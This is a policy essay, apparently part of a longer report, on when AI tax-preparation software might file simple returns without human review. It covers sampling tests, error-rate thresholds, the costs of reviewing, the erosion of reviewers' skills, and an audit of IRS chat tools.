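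| Unaided filing: a person re-prepares a random sample after filing | At most 2 errors in 628 checked returns | Errors in the sample, IRS notices and customers' complaints | A third error among the last 628 returns checked, two errors with the same cause, a new model, or a relevant change in the law |

Reviewers miss some errors in the full-review stage, so the number of corrections has to be scaled up to estimate how many drafts were wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, 7 corrections in 2,000 drafts imply about 10 wrong drafts, or 0.5%. After allowing for chance, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.94%. If reviewers really caught only 60%, that upper limit would be about 1.1%, which is too high. The planted errors used to estimate the catch rate therefore have to be about as hard to find as real ones.

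A system that gets 1 return in 500 wrong would pass all three numerical tests at the first attempt about 65% of the time. One that gets 1 in 100 wrong would have about a 5% chance of passing even the first test. Over any 628 checked returns, the trigger in the last stage would send back the worse system about 95% of the time, but it would also send back the better one about 13% of the time.

When review returns, a person checks new drafts before filing. The vendor would still have to help affected customers amend the returns already filed.

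The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many returns the vendor files. At $60 each, re-preparing 628 returns costs $37,680. That is 38 cents per return for a vendor with 100,000 customers in the class and about $19 for a firm with 2,000. A small firm would do better to keep reviewing its returns or to pool its results with other firms that use the same version.

Under Circular 230, a certified public accountant would have to stop after the second stage. The last two stages would require either a change in those rules or a product that people use to file their own returns. Even then, the taxpayer's declaration that she has examined the return would have to change or become true in some other way.

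### Keeping people who can review

The triggers for restoring review are useful only if people are available to do it. If the vendor with 100,000 customers had to restore a ten-minute check on every return, it would need nearly 16,700 hours of work, or about 42 full-time reviewers over a ten-week season. Reviewing the random sample, at an hour per return, would have given regular practice to the equivalent of fewer than two full-time reviewers.

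*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 13 employees of an accounting firm and three outside specialists. In 2008 the firm had adopted a program that calculated the depreciation of its clients' equipment, buildings and other fixed assets and produced finished tax reports. The firm hadn't planned to drop review, and its accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but they came to send them to the tax agency without checking them. When the agency had questions, one accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested.

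The program rarely failed, which is partly why nobody noticed that the accountants were losing their skills. It could explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked at the explanations. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date but did not test whether the others had learned anything. Two accountants who joined at about the time the program arrived never learned the subject as deeply as an older colleague.

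In 2015 the firm decided to replace the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. The employee with the specialist knowledge soon left. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had allocated certain depreciation differences, because the old program had done it automatically and some of the accountants hadn't known it was necessary. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's supplier to fix the problem.

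To recover their skills, the accountants needed mandatory training, workshops on example cases and new manuals, which they wrote. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The researchers learned of the problem only because an accountant mentioned it in passing, according to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*, so similar cases may well go unrecorded.

This evidence comes from a single firm, relies in large part on what people remembered later, and supports both sides of the argument about review. For seven years the firm in effect filed without human review, and its accountants remembered fewer errors and fewer questions from the tax agency. Problems began when the firm no longer had the software. A vendor that drops review should therefore worry most about what happens when it needs its reviewers again.

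Random checks can help keep reviewers in practice if the vendor rotates them among many people, so that 40 reviewers each re-prepare about 16 returns a season. The vendor could also move reviewers to more complicated returns that use the same knowledge. New staff need practice most because they have no existing skills to rely on. HMRC's plan would explore fallback arrangements for software that fails, and these could include a tested list of available reviewers.

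### Who should hold the evidence

The vendor has the most detailed evidence, including every interview, draft and correction, and can act on it the same day. But it also profits from a good result. If it alone decides which returns to sample and what counts as an error, outsiders can't tell whether a reported error rate of 0.5% reflects accurate returns or a lenient definition of error.

An independent tester has less reason than the vendor to overstate a product's accuracy. Columbia's lab, a university group, has built a test and used it to compare vendors' models, but outside groups seldom have access to real returns.

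The tax authority has real returns from every vendor's customers and third-party data to check some of them. It could draw a random sample that no vendor had chosen. Its main weakness is that it sees only what people report. It may also care more about missing revenue than about overpayments, and it won't necessarily measure anything well just because it has the data.

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (TIGTA, 2026) is an audit of the IRS's chat tools for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It found that the agency had never assessed whether the tools were accurate or effective and had no performance measures for them. The IRS began a trial of live chat with employees in 2017, extended it in 2019 to people who had verified their identity, and added an automated chatbot in 2021. It made live chat permanent in June 2025.

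Even the basic counts were unreliable. One employee appeared to be handling 603 chats at once in a system that allowed three. The reports for 2023 and 2024 listed 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats, and managers knew the totals disagreed but had not looked into it. The chatbot asked users whether its information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would improve the service, but officials told TIGTA that nobody collected or reviewed the answers.

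TIGTA set out to determine whether the chats provide an "effective and efficient service", but FedScoop's *IRS live chat apps have room for improvement, watchdog finds* reads the audit more favourably and reports this as a finding. TIGTA found that 44 of the 53 search terms it tried on the chatbot got no useful response. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and doesn't use generative AI, so the audit doesn't show how accurate AI tax software is. It does show that a trial can become permanent without anyone having set a test for it to pass. The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and says it has already carried out four.

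As with the volunteer preparers, the IRS reports higher accuracy than an outsider found. Its Data Book puts its phone staff's accuracy on tax law questions at 86.3% in 2025, while TIGTA found 54% accuracy at walk-in centres. The two figures cover different services and questions, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in accuracy.

Dividing the testing among several parties would be safer. The tax authority could draw the sample, independent accountants could re-prepare the returns, and the vendor could supply its records and pay for the work. Publishing the raw counts, including returns checked and errors found, would let anyone repeat the arithmetic.

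### Permanent or conditional sign-off

One argument for permanently requiring a human to sign off on every return is that a signature gives the client and the IRS someone who has to answer for the return, which no test can do. This fits the IRS's existing guidance to practitioners. A human reviewer may also notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, and test results describe an earlier version of the law or the model. The accounting firm also found that keeping reviewers is easier than getting them back.

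But a signature doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the work. The firm's accountants were responsible for their reports during all the years they filed them unchecked. A permanent rule would also apply however accurate the software has become. If only 1 return in 10,000 is wrong and each error costs $170, a $10 check that catches 70% of errors costs $100,000 per 10,000 returns and prevents about $119 of losses. Someone still has to be responsible for mistakes, but the law could make the vendor responsible.

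Removing review conditionally would let firms spend the hours saved on complicated returns, where reviewers find more errors. It would also give vendors a reason to measure their error rates.

The conditions are difficult to enforce when restoring review is inconvenient. If the third error turns up in early April, restoring review could delay thousands of returns past the deadline. The vendor may have laid off its reviewers, and customers will be used to filing in minutes. A regulator under pressure could decide that the three errors were bad luck, and it might be right, given the 13% false alarm rate.

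Permission to file without human review could expire each year unless a new independent sample supports renewing it. Review would then return if nobody collected the evidence, whereas the IRS's live chat became permanent by default. Expiry would not supply the missing reviewers, so the vendor should also have to show before each filing season that it could call on enough of them.

For a narrow class of simple returns, there is a better case for removing review conditionally than for requiring permanent sign-off, as long as those safeguards are in place. If they aren't, permanent sign-off is the safer rule, even though some reviewers will sign returns they haven't checked.
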